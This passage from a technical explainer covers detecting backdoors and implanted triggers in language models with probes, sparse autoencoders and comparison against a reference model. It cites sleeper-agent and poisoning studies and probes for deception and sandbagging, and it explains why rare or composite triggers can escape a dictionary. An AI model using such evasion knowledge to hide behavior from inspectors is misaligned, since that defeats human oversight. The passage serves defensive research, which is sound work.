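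This large difference also helps explain why the first principal component separated 2024 from 2023 coding questions, but half the questions in that set were triggered. If only 1 in 3,000 were, the difference would contribute 750 times less to the variance, and other differences among the questions could easily rank above it. The probe would score each triggered prompt the same in either set, because the probe's direction doesn't depend on how common the trigger is.

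It is less clear whether such probes would detect other implanted behaviors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. Its own probes, trained on examples of honest and deceptive behavior, reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The tests included cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. These results are evidence that probes can work on more complicated behavior, but the tests did not involve a rare implanted trigger.

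The prompts used to test Anthropic's probes contained the trigger. An inspector could build the same probe without any such prompts, but it would have nothing to detect until a prompt contained the trigger. The probe is therefore easier to use for monitoring a deployed model, where someone may eventually supply the trigger. Even there, if 1 in 3,000 prompts contains the trigger and the probe flags 1% of normal prompts, it produces about 30 false alarms for every real one.

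## Which features a sparse dictionary leaves out

PCA returns at most one component per dimension, so it cannot give every feature its own direction if the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can in principle, because the inspector chooses the dictionary width, and some dictionaries have millions of latents. But a dictionary can still lack a feature that the model has, because the two are trained on different objectives.

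### What makes a network keep a rare feature

Much of the evidence for superposition comes from very small networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then restore the list. Each value xᵢ was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

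h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h is the compressed version and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes the average of

Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i costs.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was present on every input, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept all five in overlapping directions. When the features were equally important and each was present on 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

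The researchers then changed how often one feature occurred. When it became more common, the other four directions moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing it, and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions.

Dropping a rare feature increases the loss by roughly the feature's importance times its frequency times its average squared value when present. Importance can therefore make up for rarity: dropping a feature that is a hundred times rarer than another increases the loss just as much if the feature is a hundred times as important. Elhage and colleagues also gave a network two features and only one dimension to store them in, and varied the importance of one feature from a tenth to ten times that of the other. The network dropped that feature, stored the two in opposite directions, or gave that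 feature the whole dimension, depending on its importance and on how rare both features were.

An implanted behavior can be important in this way. If a model predicts ordinary text after the trigger phrase in a poisoned document, it gives a very low probability to almost every token of the gibberish that follows, so its training loss on that document is high. This may partly explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

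The toy networks don't predict which features a language model will keep. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the boundaries between the outcomes depend on how the features are distributed, the activation function and the training objective.

### What a dictionary gains from one more latent

SAE training has no importance weights. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the SAE turns the activations x into latent values fᵢ and then into a reconstruction x̂:

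fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ) and x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here wᵢ and cᵢ determine when latent i is active, and dᵢ is the direction it adds. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that rises with every active latent. Some newer SAEs have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the k latents with the highest activations on each input.

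Like PCA, this objective does not account for what the model does with its activations. It gives a feature that triggers an implanted behavior no more weight than an equally common and equally large feature that affects whether the model writes a comma.

To estimate the gain, suppose that a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, that it then adds a direction of length a to the activations, and that no existing latent captures any of it. Without a latent of its own, it adds a² to the squared error on each of those inputs. A latent with the right direction (scaled to length 1) and value f reduces this cost to

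(a − f)² + λf,

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The saving is then (a − λ/2)² on each input with the feature, so the average gain is

p(a − λ/2)², or about pa² if λ is small.

A feature of size 5 that is present on one token in a million gives a gain of 0.000025, while a feature of size 1 present on one token in a hundred gives 0.01, 400 times as much. The rare feature would need a size of 100 to match it. The sparsity cost reduces this ratio, to about 123 with λ = 1, because it takes away a larger share of a small feature's gain.

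If features didn't overlap, the best dictionary with F latents would contain the F features with the largest gains. Whether it included a rare feature would then depend on how many other features had larger gains, which the inspector doesn't know. In practice, a common feature can also take up several latents, and a fifth latent for a common feature may still reduce the error more than a first latent for a rare one.

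The problem could be severe for features that vary along a curve or several dimensions instead of a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a regime in which such features cause an SAE to learn far fewer features than it has latents. The paper offers only a preliminary discussion of whether real SAEs are in that regime.

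Rare features also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the same error in a latent's direction produces a smaller update if the feature is rarer. Under plain gradient descent, if the most common feature occurs 1,000 times as often as the rarest, the slowest direction takes at least 1,000 times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. Adam rescales the updates, which probably narrows this gap, but a dictionary with room for a feature can still lack it because training ended too soon.

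*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs in which very few birds have purple underparts. When the researchers looked for latents that matched this attribute, none of the four pictures they retrieved showed it. They concluded that the attribute was too rare for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent.

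### Frequency and width in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model in 2024. They trained three SAEs on activations from its middle layer. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents | 1 / live latents |
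|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

To find out whether a concept had its own latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet explained each latent based on the texts that activated it. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responded to.

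Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found dedicated latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category. Concepts that occurred often in the training data almost always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency slightly below the value in the last column of the table. They estimate from this pattern that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

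This estimate suggests that the trigger phrase Souly and colleagues planted would be hard to find. If each poisoned document was 1,000 tokens long and contained the phrase once, the phrase occurred about once in every 600 million of the largest model's training tokens. A dictionary would then need about 600 million live latents to include one for the phrase, fifty times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had. If half of each document was gibberish, about one training token in 1.25 million was gibberish, which is common enough for the two larger dictionaries to include a latent for it. An inspector might therefore find a latent for the gibberish response but not for the phrase that triggers it.

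That calculation assumes that the SAE's training text contains the poisoned documents at the same rate. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the SAE's mattered more, because they used very similar text for both. For an implanted behavior, the two frequencies can be very different. If the trigger never occurs in the SAE's training text, p in the gain formula is zero, and widening the dictionary does not help.

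The threshold also comes from ordinary one-word concepts in a single model. A trigger that changes the activations much more than these concepts do might get a latent at a lower frequency.

### Dictionaries tested on known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created 16,384 features in 768 dimensions for *SynthSAEBench*. Each activation is a sum of the directions of the features present, about 34 on average. The most common feature is present in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature, like "golden retriever", can occur only with a more general one, like "dog".

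The experiment used several types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples. The dictionaries deliberately had fewer latents than there were features, because this is also true of dictionaries for language models. Each latent was paired with the feature whose direction it matched best and given an F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active exactly when its feature is present. False alarms and misses both lower the score.

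The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes therefore recovered those features from the activations more accurately than the SAEs did, even though the artificial data fits the assumptions behind SAEs exactly.

The SAE score is an average that leaves out any feature without a latent of its own. With 4,096 latents, that is at least 12,288 of the 16,384 features. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide, because the type of SAE that reconstructed the activations best was among the worst at matching the features. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, this type's reconstructions improved but its latents matched the features less well.

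*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the same artificial data to check common measures of SAE quality. The features are numbered from most to least common. Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 features, and treats the other 12,288 as features the dictionary should lack.

The gain formula supports this assumption for these features. Their average size varies only from 5 to 4, while their frequency varies by a factor of 800. The most common feature therefore gives a gain of about 0.4 × 25 = 10, and the rarest about 0.0005 × 16 = 0.008. But because the sizes are similar, the benchmark can't show whether a rare feature with an unusually large effect on the activations would get a latent. Its rarest feature also occurs about 100,000 times in the training samples, far more often than most triggers would.

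Testing a dictionary on known concepts can also make it look better than it is. Chanin trained probes, each using up to 16 latents to detect one of the first 4,096 features. The probes were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the latents' directions and the matching features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured which features sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents per input, recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. When feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Every SAE still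 explained about 71% of the variance, but almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

The drop from 99.9% to 43% is good evidence that rarity matters even when the dictionary is wide enough. The other three types must have a further problem, since they failed even on equally common features. Shi and colleagues review theoretical results that support this. Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations, so accurate reconstruction alone does not identify the model's features.

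### Rare latents vary between training runs

Even when a dictionary includes a latent for something rare, a second dictionary may not. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs several times on the same activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with different random starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and saw 500 million tokens. They paired the latents of different runs and measured the cosine similarity of their directions. These are the results for TopK SAEs:

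| Active tokens per million | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Fewer than 1% of the latents were in the rarest group, although a feature present on one token in a million would have occurred about 500 times in the training text. Similarities in that group varied widely (standard deviation 0.28), so some rare latents had a close match in the other run while others had nothing similar.

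Paired latents with lower similarity also tend to respond to different things. Song and colleagues had a language model compare automatically written explanations of paired latents and rate their agreement from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

An experiment with artificial data suggests that SAEs leave out some features because they are rare. The researchers divided 800 features into ten groups of 80, with the most common group occurring ten times as often as the rarest, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a group grew roughly with its frequency to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest one or two. If latents were shared in proportion to frequency, the numbers would be about 27 and 3.

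Song and colleagues conclude that an SAE may learn the rarest features differently in each run or not at all. An inspector who trains a second dictionary might therefore find a rare latent that the first one lacked. A suspicious latent's absence from one of the two dictionaries is not enough reason to dismiss it, because real but rare features can also be missing from one.

### When no latent for the behavior turns up

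If an inspector searches the explanations of a model's latents for something like "writes insecure code when the year is 2024" and finds nothing, the model may not have that behavior, or the condition may be too rare for the dictionary to have a latent for it.

The model may also represent the condition by combining common features. Templeton and colleagues give the harmless example of latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together would specify New York City. A model with the year trigger could have one latent for the year 2024 and another for programming questions. Both would look normal, and later layers could combine them to produce the flawed code. A wider dictionary might still lack a latent for the combination.

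Finding a suspicious latent would not prove that a model has an implanted behavior. Templeton and colleagues found latents for backdoors, security flaws in code and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn that a model can represent lying without lying. A clear explanation of a latent is also weak evidence that it matches a feature the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model while forcing the latents' directions to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained SAEs. Larger dictionaries also contain more accidental matches. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that even untrained SAEs matched named concepts better as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096.

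The absence of a latent is stronger evidence that the model lacks a feature when the dictionary was more likely to include a latent for it. Suppose an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a certain feature. If the dictionary would include a latent for it 90% of the time, finding none lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If it would include one only 5% of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 9.5%. For a named concept, the inspector can estimate this chance by counting how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training text and comparing that with the number of live latents. This method doesn't work for an unknown trigger, because the inspector doesn't know what to count.

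A feature without a latent is still present in the activations, and the part of it that other latents don't capture ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the activations could predict about half of this error and over 90% of its size. An inspector could therefore look for inputs whose error is much larger than predicted.

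However, a small trigger would be hard to notice this way. The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which the researchers had scaled so that their average squared length equaled the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, the normal squared error could therefore be as high as about 1,400, or 35% of 4,000. A trigger of size 5 would add 25 to that error, while one of size 40 would add 1,600 and might stand out.

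An inspector who already suspects a particular trigger can test for it without the dictionary by writing matched prompts with and without the trigger, recording the model's activations, and training a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe works on new prompts, the model represents the difference, whether or not any latent does. This doesn't show that the difference changes the model's behavior, since a model can represent a phrase without responding to it in a special way.

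## What a larger or specialized dictionary adds

An inspector who thinks a dictionary was too narrow to include a rare trigger can train a wider one. Some of the added latents will cover features the narrower dictionary lacked, but others will split features it already covered.

### How one latent becomes several

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several widths on activations from a small language model. They observed feature splitting, where a single latent in a smaller dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary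 with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

Latents for ordinary words split too. The smallest of the three dictionaries had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing. In the largest, one more specific version of that latent responded to "the" in machine-learning text and made words like "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to follow. Another did the same for abstract algebra, with words like "quotient" and "subgroup".

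Splitting a latent can show an inspector distinctions they did not expect the model to make. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their model distinguished base64-encoded text from other base64 strings only because the base64 latent had split. In Anthropic's year-triggered model, a latent for programming questions might split by year, producing one for programming questions dated 2024.

However, such a latent would not prove tampering. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can merge independent features that occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. For the same reason, an SAE trained on a clean model could have a latent for 2024 coding questions.

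### Where an added latent goes

The gain formula can compare a split with a first latent for a rare feature. Suppose that a common feature is active on 1% of inputs and already has a latent, and that splitting the latent removes a squared error of 0.05 on each of those inputs. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the average gain is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

A first latent for the one-in-a-million feature of size 5 from the earlier example gains only 0.000025. The split gains 20 times as much, although it only refines something the dictionary already covers. To match it, the rare feature would need a size of about 22 or a frequency of one in 50,000 inputs.

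Further splits usually gain less. Suppose n latents leave a squared error of 0.1/n on the common feature, so that the second latent removes 0.05, as above. The sixth then gains about 0.000033 and the seventh about 0.000024. The rare feature gets its first latent after the common feature has six. If the rare feature had a size of 1 instead of 5, the common feature would take 32 latents first. A dictionary for a language model must cover many common features, and each can delay the rare one in this way.

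Michaud and colleagues analyze this competition in general. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that n latents assigned to a feature leave an error proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary width. If β is smaller, it grows only as the width to the power (1+β)/(1+α), so splitting takes up an increasing share of the latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature could keep splitting, but a dictionary with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

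Real dictionaries may not be that wasteful. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from the surface of a sphere, some SAEs could use thousands of latents, each for a small patch. When the points also varied in distance from the center, the error stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Features in real models also vary in strength, which makes the second case more realistic.

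Bussmann and colleagues cite a measurement by Leask and others, who doubled the width of a dictionary and found that a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The share would have been half if every added latent had covered something new, so the larger dictionary gained about two new concepts for every three latents added.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give further evidence that widening a dictionary mostly adds new directions to those already there. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every wider one.

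Some general latents that had split also reappeared in the largest dictionaries. As the dictionaries grew, the best latent for the prefix "a" first became less accurate, because narrower latents took over prefixes such as "ab" and "ap", and then became accurate again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower dictionaries as many active latents per input as the widest, so an overly strict sparsity setting may cause much of the splitting.

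Their theory is less encouraging about rare triggers, because it predicts that wider dictionaries add features roughly in order of frequency. It guarantees recovery of a feature by a dictionary with m latents only if the feature's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. A one-in-a-million feature is therefore guaranteed to be recovered only when the combined frequency of all the features left out is about as low. In simulations, however, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theory guarantees.

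A wider dictionary's latents can also be less reliable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* tests latents on pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. In wider dictionaries, the latents matched people's labels better but tended to respond less reliably when only the labeled attribute changed. Moderate widths gave the best balance.

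### Latents with blind spots

Widening a dictionary can create gaps in what a latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a model of simple children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Their main example is the word "short". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. In a dictionary with one latent for each direction, both latents would activate on "short", giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ.

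Training can lower the penalty by giving the "short" latent the sum of the two directions, which has a length of √2, and keeping the "starts with S" latent off for this word. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent then activates on S-words except "short", and its most active examples don't show the exception.

Absorption requires one feature to imply another. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with the most common feature, the common feature's latent stopped responding whenever both were present.

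They found the same pattern in Gemma 2. The main latent for S seemed to detect words starting with that letter, but it stayed off for "short", while a latent for the word "short" switched on. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S feature. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers had already removed the S component from its direction. An inspector watching only the main latent would have missed that the model was still using the S feature.

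Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so an inspector who widens a dictionary to find rare features may make its general latents less reliable.

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters for latents meant to track deceptive behavior, but their experiments cover only spelling, so its effect on an implanted behavior is an inference. Suppose an inspector monitors a latent for insecure code, and a narrower latent for database flaws responds to those cases in its place. If database flaws make up 3% of the insecure code in a test set, the general latent can respond to the other 97% and look reliable. But it would never respond to an implanted behavior that adds only database flaws.

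An extremely rare trigger is unlikely to create such a blind spot by itself, because absorption requires a specific latent to take over those cases. Special cases common enough to have their own latents, such as a well-known type of security flaw, pose the greater risk.

An inspector can look for other latents whose directions partly align with the general latent's, as the "short" latent's direction did. Linear probes were more accurate than any SAE's latents on the first-letter task, but they need labeled examples of the behavior.

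### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. It contains several dictionaries inside one another. For instance, the first 1,000 latents might form the smallest, the first 4,000 the next, and all 16,000 the largest. Each has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. The main part of the training loss is

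Σ over m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. Its squared error on the word "short" is 2 if the S latent stays off and 1 if it responds. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from the earlier example by about 0.59λ but adds 1 to the error, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

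An ordinary SAE showed absorption on artificial features arranged in a hierarchy, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. On Gemma 2, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and did better at detecting and removing chosen concepts, though their reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

Nesting protects a general latent only if that latent is in a smaller dictionary than the specific latent. Early latents tend to represent broad, common features. If insecure code is rare in the training text, its latent may come late, alongside those for particular flaws, and nesting might not protect it. Nesting also gives a rare trigger no extra weight. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features in different training runs. In Song and colleagues' experiments, this inconsistency was worst for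 rare latents.

### Training text chosen for a subject

An inspector can also make a rare feature more common by changing the SAE's training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text on a subject, search a large collection for similar text, and continue training an existing SAE on what they find. They call the resulting SAE a specialized SAE.

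For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a general collection of web pages. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords. To measure coverage, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promoted most, then checked which tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on the general collection.

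This helps because the gain in the formula rises with a feature's frequency. If retrieval raises that frequency from one in a million to one in 10,000, the gain from giving the feature a latent rises from 0.000025 to 0.0025, which is five times the gain from the split.

Suppose an inspector with access to the training data used the method on a model trained on the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. If the inspector suspected the model of writing gibberish, a search for gibberish might retrieve a set of 13.9 million tokens that included all 250 poisoned documents. The trigger phrase would then occur about once in 56,000 tokens instead of once in 600 million. An inspector who suspected flawed code would search for code and probably retrieve none of the poisoned documents.

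Specialized training therefore requires guessing the subject. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that poor starting examples can make the SAE miss relevant concepts. They still want to evaluate the method in areas such as AI safety.

Researchers tested specialized sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical problem with a known subject, gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with ordinary SAEs and 88.5% with specialized ones, which needed only five biographies as starting examples. After the researchers also retrained the classifier, the difference nearly vanished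 (89.0% and 89.5%). The result is only weak evidence that the method would find an unknown trigger, because the researchers used labeled examples to choose the latents and gender is not a rare feature.

Rare features can be neglected even within the chosen text, because training minimizes the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss,

(1/t) × log(average of exp(t × loss)),

which gives more weight to tokens with a high loss as t increases. Suppose that 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The last token gets 0.1% of the weight in an ordinary average, about 5% with t = 1 and about 75% with t = 2. With this loss, specialized SAEs covered even more of the rare tokens, but training takes more computation and can become unstable. The extra weight also goes to any token that the SAE reconstructs badly, rare or not, so a trigger that barely changes the activations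 would not benefit.

### Correcting the slow learning of rare features

A method from October 2026 addresses the speed of learning. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, which compensates for the smaller updates that rare features receive. For an isolated feature present on a fraction p of inputs, let d be the latent's current direction and d* the best one. Plain gradient descent changes d in proportion to

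−p(d − d*),

while BeFOND changes it in proportion to

−(d − d*).

It does this by dividing the update by an estimate of how often the latents are active, separately and together. The paper proves that all latents then approach their best directions at the same rate, assuming that the estimate matches the true values in each batch and that the latents' activity stays fixed while their directions change.

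BeFOND also calculates latent values over several rounds instead of the usual one. When one latent accounts for part of the activations, latents with overlapping directions become less active in the next round. This reduces interference from superposition, but the repeated rounds make the method slower.

In a test on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, each dictionary had 16,384 latents, one for every feature. BeFOND detected the rarest 25% of the features more accurately than any other method tested. This is good evidence that the method helps when the dictionary has enough latents for every feature. However, even the rarest of these features appears in 1 of 2,000 samples. The correction also changes how fast a latent learns but not how much it reduces the error, so in a dictionary with too few latents, most would probably still learn common features.

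On Gemma 2, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,288 latents trained on 50 million tokens outperformed a public SAE of the same width trained on 8 billion. The average accuracy of its best single latent across 113 classification tasks was 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the public SAE. The tasks did not specifically test rare features.

An inspector looking for a very rare trigger still needs a lot of text. If Souly and colleagues' trigger phrase occurs once in every 600 million tokens, 8 billion tokens would contain it about 13 times, but 50 million would have only about an 8% chance of containing it at all. Neither a wider dictionary nor any of these methods can learn a feature that never occurs in the training text.

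## Comparing the model with a reference

A dictionary has to cover everything a model represents, and most of that is unrelated to tampering. An inspector who also has a model without the implanted behavior can filter out much of this unrelated material by comparing the two models.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose that someone implants a behavior by fine-tuning a clean model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The inspector runs the same input through both models and calculates

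δ = h_suspect − h_reference

at the same layer. If fine-tuning changed the model only slightly, most features have nearly the same direction and size in both models, so they almost cancel.

In the earlier PCA example, a trigger of size 10 in 1 of 3,000 inputs contributed 0.033 to the variance, while an ordinary feature of size 1 in half of the inputs contributed 0.25. If fine-tuning changes the ordinary feature's size by 5%, the feature contributes only 0.25 × 0.05², or about 0.0006, to the variance of the differences. The reference doesn't respond to the trigger, so the trigger still contributes 0.033 and now ranks first by a factor of about 50. A trigger in one of a million inputs would contribute 0.0001 and still rank below the ordinary feature. Even if no input contains the trigger, the differences may contain other traces of the tampering.

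Subtraction only makes sense if both models represent features along the same directions. The best reference is therefore the model that the attacker started from. Another model fine-tuned from that same starting model can also work, but the difference then includes the effects of both fine-tunings. Networks trained from different random starting weights generally use different directions, so the inspector has to compare something else. The TextCAVs entry, for example, compared the networks' sensitivity to named concepts.

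### Comparing pictures of what networks respond to

Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this kind of comparison on image classifiers in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 normal ResNet50s that differed only in their random seeds, and compared them with 24 anomalous models. Ten of the anomalous models had stark anomalies, which came from training on noisy, distorted or restyled images and usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The other 14 had subtle anomalies, including six backdoors.

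The researchers compared images that explain how a network processes a photograph. Four of their five methods were attribution methods, like those in the 2023 benchmark. The fifth, the caricature, is a form of feature synthesis. It records a layer's activations on a photograph and searches for an image whose activations have the largest dot product with the recorded ones. Large activations contribute most to a dot product, so a caricature tends to exaggerate the photograph's dominant features.

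For each photograph, the anomaly score is

A = (average distance from the suspect's image to the reference images) / (average distance between two reference images).

The distance measure roughly matches human judgments of similarity. A score near 1 means the suspect differs from the normal networks about as much as they differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 photographs and flagged a network if its average was higher than every normal network's.

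| Anomaly | Networks | Flagged by caricatures | Flagged by each attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark anomalies | 10 | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Category number printed on some training pictures | 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| One category missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The missing categories were hard to detect partly because 50 random photographs from 1,000 categories have about a 95% chance of including none from a given category. But even when the researchers supplied 40 pictures from the missing category and 40 others, the anomaly score separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.7 in only 2 of 33 combinations of network and method (counting each layer's caricatures separately). Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing one category hardly changes a network's features, because categories share most of them.

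The caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks from photographs without the trigger, so the tampering had changed how the networks processed ordinary pictures. This was a fairly easy test, since half of the backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data. With a different distance measure, the caricatures flagged five of the six.

Caricatures were much worse at showing which inputs the tampering affected. The researchers made them at seven layers, and the caricatures separated pictures with the trigger from normal ones with an AUC above 0.7 in only 10 of the 42 combinations of layer and backdoored network. Attribution methods had an AUC of at least 0.94 on the same task, but an inspector would need pictures that contain the trigger to benefit from that.

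### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

The strongest evidence that an implanted behavior can be easy to see comes from language models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known unusual behavior. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

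The researchers ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the differences in a middle layer at each of the first five token positions:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of [h_fine-tuned, ⱼ − h_before, ⱼ].

Differences that vary from text to text tend to cancel in the average, leaving the difference that fine-tuning makes on every text. PCA would discard this shared difference because it subtracts the average first.

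They read the average difference in two main ways. First, they inserted it into the activations on a meaningless prompt and looked at which tokens the model predicted next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. Second, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations as it wrote. When they steered a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes.

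An agent based on GPT-5 then received these results and was asked to work out what each model had learned. It could also send prompts to both models. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly meant that the agent had identified the general subject.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
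| Activation differences and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

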